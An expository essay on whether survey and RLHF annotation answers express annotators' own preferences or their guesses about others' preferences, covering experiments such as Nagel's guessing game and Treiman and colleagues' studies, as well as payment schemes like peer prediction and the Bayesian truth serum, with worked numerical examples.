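# Whether survey answers report people's own preferences or what they expect others to prefer

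## What a survey answer can be reporting

Pollsters, experimental economists and companies that train chatbots ask people which of several options they prefer. They usually take the answer to be the respondent's own preference, but respondents sometimes instead name the option they expect somebody else to want, choose or reward.

Suppose an annotator, a person who labels or compares items to produce training data for an AI system, is comparing two chatbot replies to a user who asked for comments on the first chapter of a novel. One reply says in two sentences that the chapter is dull and should be cut. The other praises the dialogue and then gently recommends a tighter opening. The annotator would rather have received the blunt reply, but chooses the polite one because "people will prefer it". The dataset records the choice but not the reason for it.

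Developers use such lines in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model toward outputs that people chose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps. Annotators rank outputs, and developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output. Developers then fit a reward model to the result and adjust the language model so that it more often produces outputs that the reward model scores highly. A ranking of just two outputs, as in the example, is a pairwise comparison. The reward model is a second model that learns from many such comparisons to score any output. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, gives the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952: the probability that people choose reply A over reply B is $1/(1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))})$, where $r$ is the score. If the scores are equal, the probability is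 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. The formula has no term for why people chose a reply.

### Two kinds of answer

An own-preference answer states what the respondent prefers or thinks. Respondents give an expectation-based answer because they expect someone else to give it, want it or reward it. Someone who clicks on the polite reply could be giving either kind of answer, depending on why they chose it.

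An expectation-based answer can be the right one, depending on the annotator's role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In the first, annotators extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. An annotator who likes bluntness but sets that taste aside because the designers want courtesy is doing this job correctly. In the second, annotators supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Coyne sees two ways to learn a community's view, which are to hire people who are good at detecting it or to recruit a representative pool. People hired to detect the view have to give expectation-based answers, but members of a representative pool should give their own views, because otherwise the poll will measure guesses about public opinion. In the third role, annotators have authority, like members of a small legislature whose verdict counts because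 of who they are, so they should vote according to their own views and not how they imagine others would vote.

Instructions often leave the annotator's role unclear. Coyne cites OpenAI's instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could interpret those words according to company policy, community standards or their own understanding. Coyne calls the likely result fragmentation, meaning that answers in the same dataset follow different readings. He suggests that this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, but he does not measure it. Lambert lists whether annotators follow instructions or their own values among the open questions about preference data.

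### Whose wishes, and why guess them

"Someone else" covers at least four audiences:

- The researcher or paymaster. The annotator picks the reply that the company seems to want. In research, the corresponding problem is the demand effect, a change in answers that comes from what respondents believe the researcher hopes to find.
- Fellow respondents. The annotator picks the reply that other annotators will probably pick.
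- The end user. The annotator pictures the novelist who will read the reply.
- Society's norm. The annotator picks what it is proper to say to a beginner, whether or not this particular beginner wants to hear it.

These audiences can want different things. The company's guidelines may favour candour while most annotators prefer courtesy, and the novelist may be a professional who doesn't want praise. If an annotator explains a choice by saying "people will prefer it", it is unclear which of these people they mean.

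A guess about others can also end up as the answer in different ways. The researcher may openly ask for it, either with a prediction question about how other people will answer or through vicarious annotation, where a rater says how another person or group would label an item. Wording can also prompt such a guess less openly. Among Coyne's sample prompts, "Which best fits company policy?" points the annotator to whoever is paying them, and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" points to the public. An instruction simply to evaluate whether an output is offensive is compatible with any of his three roles.

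Rewards can also lead people to report what they expect others to prefer. A researcher can ask respondents for their own opinions but reward them, with money or approval, for matching other respondents' answers. Social pressure can have the same effect even when nobody asks for such an answer or pays for it, as when a respondent picks the polite reply to avoid looking unkind.

Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, compared wordings and payments in a single experiment. They recruited 751 people in the United States and described a game to them in which one player decides how to split $10 with another. In one version the decider starts with all the money and can give some away; in the other both start with $5 and the decider can also take. Participants saw one version and rated how socially appropriate each possible action was, under one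 of five sets of rules:

| What participants had to do | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Give their own rating | None |
| Guess the most common rating among those who gave their own | $2 if right |
| The same guess | None |
| Give their own rating, according to the instructions | $2 for matching the most common rating in their group |
| Guess the most common rating among participants in the study | None |

Under all five sets of rules, people judged taking money to be less appropriate than not giving it, even when the players ended up with the same sums either way. The gap was largest among people who gave their own ratings and smallest among people who had to match one another. The bonus had no detectable effect on the ratings. For the people who had to match one another, though, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, because the paid group was asked for their own view and the unpaid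 group was asked for a guess.

Huffman and colleagues also checked whether participants understood how to earn the bonus. In the group asked for their own view but paid for matching others' answers, about half got it wrong at first. Apart from an obviously wrong option, the only incorrect choice was to report one's own view, so most of them had presumably taken the wording at face value. Participants had to choose the right option before continuing. In a survey without that check, paying for agreement could fail to change many answers because respondents had not noticed what the pay rewarded.

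A limit of this experiment is that people's own ratings were of *social* appropriateness, which Huffman and colleagues say nobody can separate from perceptions of other people. This matters for the definitions above because the ratings are people's own judgements about society's norm, which differ from pure taste.

### Why one recorded answer does not settle it

Economists face a more general form of this problem, because different combinations of what a person wants and what they expect can lead to the same choice. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, discusses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness.

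Manski imagines two kinds of proposer. A selfish one maximises their own expected payoff. A fair-minded one maximises the expected product of the two payoffs, and so cares equally about both. He combines each with three expectations about the responder. In a confident proposer's mind, the chance of acceptance starts at one half for an offer of nothing and reaches certainty at an even split. A wary proposer thinks that it starts at zero and reaches certainty at an even split. A pessimist thinks that it starts at zero and reaches certainty only when the responder gets everything. With $10 to divide, the best offers are these:

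| | Confident | Wary | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | $2.50 | $5 | $5 |
| Fair-minded | $5 | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six types offer $5. Someone who sees that offer cannot tell whether the proposer values fairness or fears a refusal.

The annotator's click has the same structure. Let $u$ be how much more the annotator likes the polite reply than the blunt one, $e$ how much more they expect users to like it, and $w$ the weight, between 0 and 1, that they put on users' wishes. As a simple illustration, suppose that they click on the polite reply when

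$$(1-w)\,u + w\,e > 0.$$

If $u$ and $e$ are both positive, the annotator chooses the polite reply whatever the value of $w$. If the annotator mildly dislikes the polite reply ($u=-1$) but expects users to like it a good deal ($e=2$), the annotator still chooses it when $w$ exceeds one third. The dataset contains none of these three numbers, and collecting more clicks would not reveal them. If 70 of 100 annotators choose the polite reply, all 70 may like it better, or 40 may like it better while the other 30 defer to what they expect users to like.

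Cases where $u$ and $e$ agree are also likely to be common. Many replies are better than their rivals for both the annotator and everyone else. The false consensus effect adds to this agreement, because people who hold a view tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't hold it.

### What else a researcher can observe

Manski proposes asking people for their expectations directly, as probabilities, instead of inferring them from choices. An annotator would be asked which reply they prefer and what share of users will prefer the polite one. If they prefer the blunt reply but expect 80% of users to prefer the polite one, their preference differs from their expectation. An annotator who prefers the polite reply and also answers 80% could still be reporting either one in their first answer.

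Bicchieri and Xiao introduced a procedure of this kind for research on social norms in 2009. *Measuring norms* (Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough, 2024) describes how respondents first report their own belief about the most appropriate action, without payment for accuracy, and then earn money for predicting what others reported. Respondents can still shade the unpaid report toward what sounds good, a threat that Aycinena and colleagues set out to assess. Adding a prediction question therefore measures the expectation but does not guarantee that the other answer reports the respondent's own preference.

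A researcher can also vary the audience by telling a random half of the annotators that only the engineers will see their choices, and the other half that the choices will shape replies to the public. If the share choosing each answer differs between the two halves, the audience mattered to at least some annotators, though the comparison does not identify which ones. If the shares do not differ, the annotators may have been reporting their own preferences, or they may think that engineers and the public want the same thing. Similarly, if a bonus for matching others changes no one's answers, people may have ignored it, or they may already have been guessing what others would choose.

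A change of wording is harder to interpret, since it can change answers even when people aren't guessing about others. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short stretches of driving in a simple game with points for coins and for reaching a goal. One stretch might collect more points while the other showed better decisions. The researchers kept the scoring rules the same and tried to shift people toward a particular standard of comparison by showing them the relevant calculations, training them, or changing only the question. Each method worked for at least one standard, although the reworded question had significant effects only in some settings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that judgements in RLHF are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences.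 A researcher who rewords a question and sees the answers change therefore still has to show that people changed whose wishes they were considering, and did not just read the question differently.

### Three things that look similar

Some respondents have no opinion but answer anyway. In a dataset that Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues examined in *Position* (2026), one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Other respondents have an opinion but misread the item or click at random. Neither group is guessing what others want, and repeating questions can reveal both problems. Repetition will not reveal that an annotator always picks what they think users want, because those answers are consistent. The classification in *Position* runs from absent preferences to genuine ones and has no category for such answers, though Ghafouri and colleagues do not claim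 that it is complete.

Finally, a respondent may answer in order to steer a system they know is in training. Suppose an annotator enjoys the polite reply more but marks the blunt one as better, because they want chatbots to flatter people less. They are acting on their own wish about how the system should behave in future, not predicting what someone else wants, but their answer still misreports which reply they liked.

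*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) provides the best-known evidence. In five experiments, people played the responder in the ultimatum game, and some of them learned that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. According to WashU's account of the work, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and the sums at stake ranged from $1 to $6. Those who believed they were training the AI rejected unfair offers more often, even though they lost money by doing so, and whether or not they stood to benefit from the trained system. They continued to do this when they played again after learning that their choices would no longer train an AI.

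Treiman and colleagues describe this as people instilling desired routines into AI. The behaviour is well documented, but WashU reports that the researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and Kool allowed that people might not have been thinking about future consequences at all. The behaviour persisted when participants had no AI left to influence, which fits a habit at least as well as a plan. A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), tested whether people would quickly reject unfair offers or work out that accepting them would earn more, both immediately and later. Across three experiments people rejected the offers, which the researchers take as a sign of intuition more than deliberation.

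Both studies could detect a shift because some participants did not know about any training. An ordinary annotation project has no such comparison group, because hired annotators usually know about the training.

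## Theory: paying people to agree, and peer prediction

A company can't check an annotator's preference against a fact, so if it wants to reward careful work, it has little to go on except other people's answers. The simplest reward based on those answers is agreement pay, in which money or approval depends on matching other respondents. Economists and computer scientists have worked out what agreement pay encourages people to say, and have designed payment rules that compare respondents' answers without rewarding conformity.

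### Keynes's newspaper contest

The best-known description of the problem is in Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Keynes wanted to explain why professional investors give so little attention to what a business will earn over its lifetime. He compared them to entrants in a newspaper competition. Each entrant picks the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the one whose picks come closest to the average preferences of all the entrants.

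A competitor who picks their own six favourite faces is giving an own-preference answer and will probably lose. They would do better to pick the faces that the others find prettiest. But the others want the prize too, so they aren't picking their favourites either, and a competitor who realises this will try to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Keynes calls this the third degree and believes some people practise "the fourth, fifth and higher degrees". This is beauty-contest reasoning, in which people choose an answer by guessing what others will choose, knowing that the others are guessing too. Keynes's investors reason this way to make money. It makes no sense for them to pay 25 for a share they think is worth 30 if they expect the market to value it at 20 in three months.

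The winning faces in the contest need not match anyone's taste. If all the competitors expect one another to pick a particular six, each should pick those six, even if they find them plain. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. There are more than a billion ways to choose six photographs from a hundred, and any of those sets could be an equilibrium.

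### How many steps of guessing people take

Keynes's contest is a poor tool for measuring how many steps ahead people think, because a competitor could pick the same popular face after one step of guessing or after five. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, used a game in which each step leads to a different answer. Everyone chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

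A player who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of about 50 and should choose about 33. A player who expects the others to choose 33 should choose about 22, and one who expects them to choose 22 should choose about 15. Economists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero. The average cannot be above 100, so nobody has a reason to choose more than 67. If everyone knows that, nobody has a reason to choose more than 44, then 30, and so on down to zero.

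Nagel ran four sessions of this version with 67 people in total. In each session, 15 to 18 people sat far apart in a large classroom and played four rounds. After each round, the experimenter wrote all the numbers on the blackboard and announced a prize of 20 German marks, about $13, for the winner.

In the first round the average was 36.73, which made about 25 the best choice. Nobody chose zero. Almost half of the choices were close to 33 or 22, and only 6% to 10% across all of Nagel's sessions reflected three or more steps of reasoning. Nagel also ran sessions with one-half or four-thirds in place of two-thirds. First choices again gathered around the numbers that one or two steps would give, so a fondness for 33 and 22 is unlikely to explain the pattern.

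The median choice fell from between 28 and 35 in each session's first round to between 3 and 10 in its fourth. Nagel argues that players had not learned to think further ahead. The most common choice was still two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average. Players who had not won mostly adjusted in the direction that would have served them better the last time.

When people are paid to agree, one step of reasoning about others is usually enough to change their answer. Someone who asks only what other people like will choose the majority's favourite, and going on to ask what other people expect will probably lead to the same choice. Nagel's results suggest that many people can manage that first step when they know they are playing a guessing game. Annotators may not know they are playing one, just as many of the people Huffman and colleagues paid for matching others did not know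 at first.

### Why agreement pay hides minority answers

Suppose a company shows annotators reply A, the polite comment on the novelist's chapter, and asks whether they like it. Each annotator earns $1 if their answer matches a randomly chosen colleague's. Annotators who like A put the probability that a colleague likes it too at 0.9, and even those who dislike A put it at 0.7.

If the colleague answers honestly, an annotator who dislikes A earns 70 cents on average by saying "like" and 30 cents by telling the truth. An annotator who likes A earns 90 cents on average by saying so. All of them earn the most by saying "like", so the company records unanimous approval. It would record the same approval if 60 of its 100 annotators disliked A, as long as they all believed most of their colleagues liked it. Seeing the result would then make annotators even more confident in that belief.

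When a question has two possible answers, paying people to match others' answers rewards honesty only for those who think they are probably in the majority. Some members of a minority think this because of the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's views. Lehmann (2024) mentions this as an exception to the usual result in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules. Relying on this exception would be odd, because the pay would encourage minority members to answer honestly only while they mistakenly thought they were in the majority.

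When people can choose among many answers, they also have a reason to leave out detail. Lehmann discusses a 2004 computer game in which von Ahn and Dabbish showed two players the same image and gave them points if they typed the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx, but doubts that the other player will, should type "lynx". Lehmann describes such schemes as guessing games in disguise.

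Elmalech and Grosz (2017), in *But You Promised*, apply the same reasoning to preferences. They imagine a company that pays online workers for their opinions of a new website. They warn that paying workers according to how similar their answers are would be "dangerous", because workers may list the preferences they believe most workers share. Workers who know they are in a minority have the strongest reason to do this, and they may be the ones the company most needs to hear from.

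Elmalech and Grosz did not test this warning. They compared several ways of getting workers to promise to follow the instructions, and paid none of the groups for similarity. The arithmetic above shows which answer earns an annotator more money, but some annotators will not notice the incentive and others will not care enough about a dollar to misreport what they like.

### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, a working paper that *Management Science* published the following year, begin with a similar case. A buyer has a bad experience with an eBay seller whose record is excellent. The buyer still expects the next customer to be satisfied, so if eBay rewarded agreement, the buyer would not report the bad experience. Miller and colleagues propose paying the buyer for how well their report predicts the next customer's report, which is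 a different thing from matching it. For reply A, this method, peer prediction, would work as follows:

1. The company establishes what each answer implies about a colleague. In the example, people who like A expect a colleague to like it with probability 0.9, and people who dislike A expect this with probability 0.7.
2. The annotator says "like" or "dislike", and nothing else.
3. The company converts the answer into a forecast that a randomly chosen colleague will say "like". The forecast is 0.9 if the annotator said "like" and 0.7 if the annotator said "dislike".
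4. The company looks at what the colleague said and pays the annotator according to how good the forecast was.

By choosing an answer, the annotator chooses the forecast on which their pay will depend. Someone who dislikes A believes the 0.7 forecast, and gets the company to use it by answering "dislike".

This works only if the company grades forecasts with a proper scoring rule, a rule under which people expect their best score from the forecast that they actually believe. Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose that the score is simply the probability that the forecast gave to what the colleague said. An annotator who dislikes A would then expect $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$ from telling the truth and $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$ from saying "like", so exaggerating would pay. The logarithmic rule avoids this by taking the natural logarithm of the same probability, which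 makes a confident forecast very costly when it is wrong:

| Annotator says | Forecast that the colleague says "like" | Score if the colleague says "like" | Score if the colleague says "dislike" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Like" | 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| "Dislike" | 0.7 | −0.357 | −1.204 |

An annotator who dislikes A and says so expects

$$0.7\ln 0.7+0.3\ln 0.3\approx-0.611,$$

and if the same annotator says "like", they expect

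$$0.7\ln 0.9+0.3\ln 0.1\approx-0.765.$$

The honest answer now earns more, even though the colleague probably likes A. An annotator who likes A also does better by telling the truth, with an expected score of −0.325, compared with −0.441 for lying. The scores are all negative, but the company can add the same amount to every payment without changing which answer earns the most.

The forecasts could be calculated from probabilities like those in Miller and colleagues' own example. A product is equally likely to be good or bad, and 85% of buyers are satisfied with a good product but only 45% with a bad one. A dissatisfied buyer should conclude that the product is probably bad. But the next buyer still has about a 54% chance of being satisfied, so a reward for agreement would lead the dissatisfied buyer to report satisfaction. The logarithmic rule favors the truth, with an expected score of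 −0.69 for an honest report and −0.75 for a false one. Buyers do not have to do these calculations, but they must trust that whoever runs the system has done them correctly.

### What the designer has to know

The incentive in peer prediction comes from the gap between 0.9 and 0.7, so an annotator's own taste has to be informative about a colleague's, a condition Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. In their model it fails only by coincidence, because nobody knows how good the product is and each person's experience is evidence of its quality. With tastes, it can fail without a coincidence. If the company had published a poll showing that 80% of annotators like A, annotators of both kinds might forecast 0.8, and the company could not use its forecasts to reward one answer over the other.

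A small gap also raises the amount the company must pay for careful answers. The beliefs in the example are consistent if 87.5% of annotators are expected to like A. An annotator who says "like" without reading the reply then expects a score of about −0.380, while one who reads it and answers honestly expects about −0.361, so reading gains them only 0.019 points. If reading takes effort worth 5 cents to the annotator, the company has to make each point worth more than $2.60, and at that rate the best and worst payments for a single answer are almost $6 apart. Miller and colleagues prove that some multiplier is always large enough to make effort worthwhile, and they suggest using the same multiplier to outweigh conflicts of interest. For example, an annotator who feels unkind saying "dislike" would need enough extra money to outweigh that feeling.

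The company also has to be right about what annotators believe. Suppose it assumes that annotators who dislike A think a colleague likes A with probability 0.7, but one of them puts the probability at 0.85. This annotator expects a score of −0.484 for telling the truth and −0.435 for saying "like". In this example, misreporting gives the higher expected score whenever the annotator's belief is above about 0.81. Miller and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest letting raters report their prior beliefs as well, preferably before they see the product.

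These calculations all assume that annotators care only about their average pay, but a cautious annotator might prefer a lower average with less risk. Miller and colleagues suggest paying such people in lottery tickets, so that a higher score means a better chance of a fixed prize. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) instead looks for rules under which honesty is best for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever their attitude to risk. This stronger guarantee requires a relatively simple score.

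### Everyone can still say "like"

Miller and colleagues proved that honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, so annotators should tell the truth if they expect the other annotators to do so. Lehmann points out that this guarantee is weaker than when someone can check answers against the facts, because honesty can then be the best policy whatever others do.

Suppose every annotator says "like" regardless of what they think. The company forecasts "like" with probability 0.9 every time and is always right, so each annotator earns $\ln 0.9\approx-0.105$. An annotator who said "dislike" while everyone else said "like" would earn less, $\ln 0.7\approx-0.357$, so universal "like" is also an equilibrium. It pays everyone more than honesty does, since honest annotators expect −0.325 if they like A and −0.611 if they dislike it. Theorists call it an uninformative equilibrium because the answers no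 longer depend on what people privately think.

Choosing another scoring rule does not solve the problem. Under the quadratic rule, which is also proper, annotators who always say "like" each earn 0.98, while honest ones expect 0.82 or 0.58. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite a more general result by Jurca and Faltings. When two people answer one question with two possible answers, any payment rule that relies only on their reports and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

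To make collusion harder, Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each person's comparison partner at random after the answers are in. They also show how raters can fund one another's scores, which fixes the total so that the group as a whole cannot gain by colluding. But annotators hardly need to collude to settle on "like", since it is the obvious answer if most people are expected to give it. And although a fixed total removes the extra money, annotators who all say "like" still avoid the work of reading. Shnayder and colleagues report that experimenters disagree about how much this matters in practice.

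### Using several questions at once

An annotator who always answers "like" is easier to recognise over several questions than on one. Dasgupta and Ghosh used this in 2013 to design a rule for questions with two possible answers. Shnayder and colleagues explain and simplify the rule.

Suppose each annotator rates several polite replies to different users. Without telling the annotators, the company chooses a reply that both an annotator and a colleague have rated to be the bonus task. If their answers to it match, the annotator earns one point. The company then compares the annotator's answer to a second reply with the colleague's answer to a third, and the annotator loses a point if those match. Because these answers are about different replies, a match reflects only how often both people give that answer in general. The penalty therefore takes back what annotators could earn merely by giving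 a popular answer.

With the probabilities from the earlier example, and assuming that the colleague is honest, each answer is worth the chance of a match on the same reply minus the chance of a match on a different one:

| What the annotator thinks | Value of saying "like" | Value of saying "dislike" |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the reply | 0.900 − 0.875 = +0.025 | 0.100 − 0.125 = −0.025 |
| Dislikes the reply | 0.700 − 0.875 = −0.175 | 0.300 − 0.125 = +0.175 |

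An honest minority answer is now worth seven times as much as an honest majority answer. If everyone always says "like", everyone receives both the bonus and the penalty every time and ends up with zero. Honest annotators earn about 0.044 points on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is *strongly truthful*, meaning that honesty earns more than any other set of strategies, except those in which everyone swaps the two words, which earn the same. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that this requires each pair of people's private signals to be positively correlated. The example meets this condition because an annotator's colleague is more likely to like a reply if the annotator likes it.

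Shnayder and colleagues show that the natural extension of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to rating scales with more than two points stays strongly truthful if each answer makes every *other* answer less likely from another annotator. Rating scales may not meet this condition. If the options are "strongly like", "like" and "dislike", an annotator who strongly likes a reply may think another annotator is more likely than usual to choose either "strongly like" or "like". The grades that students gave one another on a large online course platform did not meet the condition.

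Their alternative is the correlated agreement rule. For each pair of answers $i$ and $j$, the designer considers

$$\Delta_{ij}=P(i,j)-P(i)P(j),$$

which is the probability that two people give those answers to the same question, minus the probability that they would do so if their answers were unrelated. Where the difference is positive, the pair counts as a match, even if the two answers are not the same. The bonus and the penalty then work as before. An honest pair of annotators expects to earn the sum of all the positive differences and none of the negative ones. No other way of answering can beat this, because misreporting can only leave out some positive differences or bring in negative ones.

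The designer needs to know only which differences are positive, and with enough questions can estimate this from the answers. The guarantee is then slightly weaker, and Shnayder and colleagues call it *informed truthfulness*. No strategy pays more than honesty, and answering without looking pays strictly less, but some informed misreports may pay the same. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that such ties cannot occur if no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. On the three-point scale, "strongly like" and "like" could easily have the same pattern. An annotator could then swap one for the other without losing pay, and the company would learn the direction of a preference more reliably than its strength.

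As Shnayder and colleagues describe it, Kong and Schoenebeck's approach scores people by mutual information, a measure of how much one person's answers help predict another's. An annotator who always says "like" provides no such information. Several earlier payment rules also correspond to particular measures of information. Kong and Schoenebeck's rule can handle more than two answers with any pattern of correlation, but its strong guarantee holds only in the limit of many questions.

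An alternative to using many questions is to ask people to predict others' answers as well as give their own. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) does this with a rule that rewards answers that are more common than respondents collectively predicted.

The multi-question rules assume, as Shnayder and colleagues do, that the questions are interchangeable and independent, so that an annotator's reaction to one reply does not help predict their reaction to the next. This assumption fits preferences badly. If some annotators like politeness in every reply and others never like it, two honest annotators will agree on every reply or on none. The bonus and the penalty then cancel, and each annotator's expected payment is zero whatever they say. Real annotators are presumably somewhere in between, but the more consistent their tastes are, the less these rules reward them for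 reporting those tastes.

Shnayder and colleagues also assume that people care about their reports only for the payment. They explicitly exclude a diner who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it customers. An annotator who answers to steer a chatbot's training violates the assumption in the same way.

### What "truthful" means when the signal is a taste

In all of this work, people are truthful if they report their *signal*, meaning whatever they privately observe. Miller and colleagues' buyers observe a product's quality with some error, so their honest reports are evidence about the product. If the signal is a taste, it isn't evidence of any further fact. An annotator who dislikes a reply and says so is truthful, even if other people like the reply or the annotator changes their mind after rereading it.

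The theorems do not specify which private thought should count as the signal. If all the annotators take the question to be about what users will like, honest reports of that impression can also be an equilibrium under the same payment rule. Each answer would be truthful in the technical sense, but it would report what the annotator expects users to like rather than what the annotator prefers. Annotators might even earn more this way, since people can agree more closely about what is popular than about what they like.

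A small change to the example shows how easily this can happen. Annotators usually compare two replies, so suppose they answer "left" or "right" and the polite reply is on the left half of the time. Their tastes and beliefs are unchanged, and the company uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Consider an annotator who prefers the blunt reply and sees the polite one on the left. They expect a colleague to say "left" with probability 0.7 on this question, but 0.5 on other questions. Saying "left" is therefore worth $0.7-0.5=+0.2$, and the honest answer, "right", is worth $0.3-0.5=-0.2$. If everyone always picks the polite reply, they expect 0.5 points each, against 0.325 if everyone is honest. The company is again paying for agreement, because annotators can see which reply is polite and the penalty does not account for this.

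The company could fix this case by recording the answers as "polite" and "blunt", but it would then have to do the same for every other visible feature that people might expect their colleagues to favour, such as length or neat formatting. Shnayder and colleagues attribute the general objection to Gao and colleagues (2016), who pointed out that people may do better by coordinating on a signal the designer did not intend. Gao and colleagues propose checking a random fraction of reports against the truth, but the company has no independent record of people's tastes to check against.

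Miller and colleagues discuss a closely related difficulty from the economist Prendergast's 1993 model of "Yes Men". An employee has an opinion about a business decision and some idea of what the boss will think of it. If the employee's pay depends on predicting the boss's report, no scoring rule can extract the employee's own opinion alone. The same applies to an economist on a grant panel who knows enough computer science to guess how the computer scientists will vote.

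They propose asking about each thing separately, so panel members would rate a proposal once from the point of view of each discipline. The equivalent for annotators would be to ask separately for the preference and the expectation, as Manski does. Miller and colleagues' argument for honesty then applies if the two answers together cover everything the annotator knows that would help predict a colleague's answers. An annotator who has also noticed, for example, that colleagues tend to choose the longer reply would still have something to gain by slightly misreporting one of the two answers.

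## Theory: the Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction works only if the company already knows how annotators with each taste expect their colleagues to answer. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec of MIT published in 2004, gets this information from the respondents by asking each of them to predict what share of the group will choose each answer.

### The score

Suppose a question has $m$ possible answers and respondent $r$ chooses answer $k$. The score has two parts, which Prelec (2019), in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, simply adds together. The general version puts a weight on the second part:

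$$u^r=\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j^r}{\bar x_j}$$

- $u^r$ is the respondent's total score.
- $\bar x_j$ is the share of respondents who actually chose answer $j$, and $\bar x_k$ is that share for the respondent's own answer.
- $y_j^r$ is the share that this respondent predicted for answer $j$.
- $\bar y_j$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer $j$. To find it, the researcher averages the logarithms of the predictions and converts the result back into a share.
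- $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how much accurate prediction counts.

Prelec calls the first part the information score. It is positive if the respondent's answer is more common than predicted and negative if it is less common. The second part, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose the company asks annotators whether they would rather have received the blunt reply about the novel. They all predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Those who said yes earn $\ln(0.30/0.20)=\ln 1.5\approx0.405$, and those who said no earn $\ln(0.70/0.80)\approx-0.134$, although "no" was by far the more popular answer. Everyone's prediction was equally wrong, so everyone has the same prediction score:

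$$0.3\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3}+0.7\ln\frac{0.8}{0.7}\approx-0.028$$

If $\alpha=1$, the totals are 0.377 for "yes" and −0.162 for "no". The average over all annotators is then exactly zero, as it is in any large sample when $\alpha=1$.

### Why an honest minority answer pays

In that example, the people who said yes benefited because everyone had underestimated how many of them there were. To see why they should have expected this, suppose all the annotators start out believing that the share who prefer the blunt reply is either 10% or 30%, with equal probability, so everyone knows that this group is a minority.

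An annotator who prefers it has one extra piece of evidence, their own taste. They were three times as likely to have this taste if the true share is 30% as if it is 10%, so they should put the probability of a 30% share at 75% and expect 25% of annotators to say yes. An annotator who prefers the polite reply should put the probability of a 30% share at about 44% and expect 18.75% to say yes.

If the true share is 30%, the geometric mean of these predictions is about 20%, so "yes" turns out to be surprisingly common. If the true share is 10%, the geometric mean is about 19% and "yes" is surprisingly rare. People who prefer the blunt reply think that the first case is three times as likely as the second. When everyone else is honest, the expected information scores are:

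| What the annotator prefers | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The blunt reply | +0.123 | −0.066 |
| The polite reply | −0.202 | +0.007 |

Paying annotators for agreement would have led both kinds to say no, but under the Bayesian truth serum both do best by telling the truth. The intuition, as Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019) explain in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, is that people who hold a view expect those who don't hold it to underestimate how common it is.

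The general argument rests on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let $\omega$ be the true distribution of views, so that $\omega_k$ is the share of people who hold view $k$. Consider one honest colleague whose own view is $s$. That colleague predicts a share of $P(k\mid s)$ for answer $k$. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\omega_k}{P(k\mid s)}=\frac{P(\omega\mid k,s)}{P(\omega\mid s)}.$$

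The logarithm of the left-hand side is the information score that answer $k$ would earn if this colleague's prediction were the only one. On the right, only the numerator depends on the respondent's answer. It is the probability that someone would give to the true distribution if they held view $k$ and knew that the colleague held view $s$. By choosing an answer, the respondent therefore chooses a forecast, as in peer prediction, and that forecast earns a score under the logarithmic rule. Respondents expect the highest score from the forecast that matches their own view, whatever the colleague's view is, so this also holds after averaging over all colleagues.

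The prediction score is easier to analyze. In a large sample, one respondent's answer hardly changes the shares, and under the logarithmic rule respondents maximize their expected prediction score by reporting the shares they expect.

When everyone is honest and $\alpha=1$, one person scores higher than another only because their view turned out to be more common, relative to what everyone expected at the start, so a high score does not identify an especially honest person. If the true share in the example is 30%, annotators who prefer the blunt reply earn 0.539 more than those who prefer the polite one, even though both groups told the truth. For questions with a factual answer, Prelec shows that the scores rank people by how much probability they give to the correct answer, an idea related to the surprisingly popular rule.

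### The false consensus effect

The rule depends on people taking their own view as a sign of what others think. Psychologists found long before 2004 that people do something like this. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, reported four studies in which people saw their own responses as relatively common and thought that different responses revealed more about the personality of whoever gave them.

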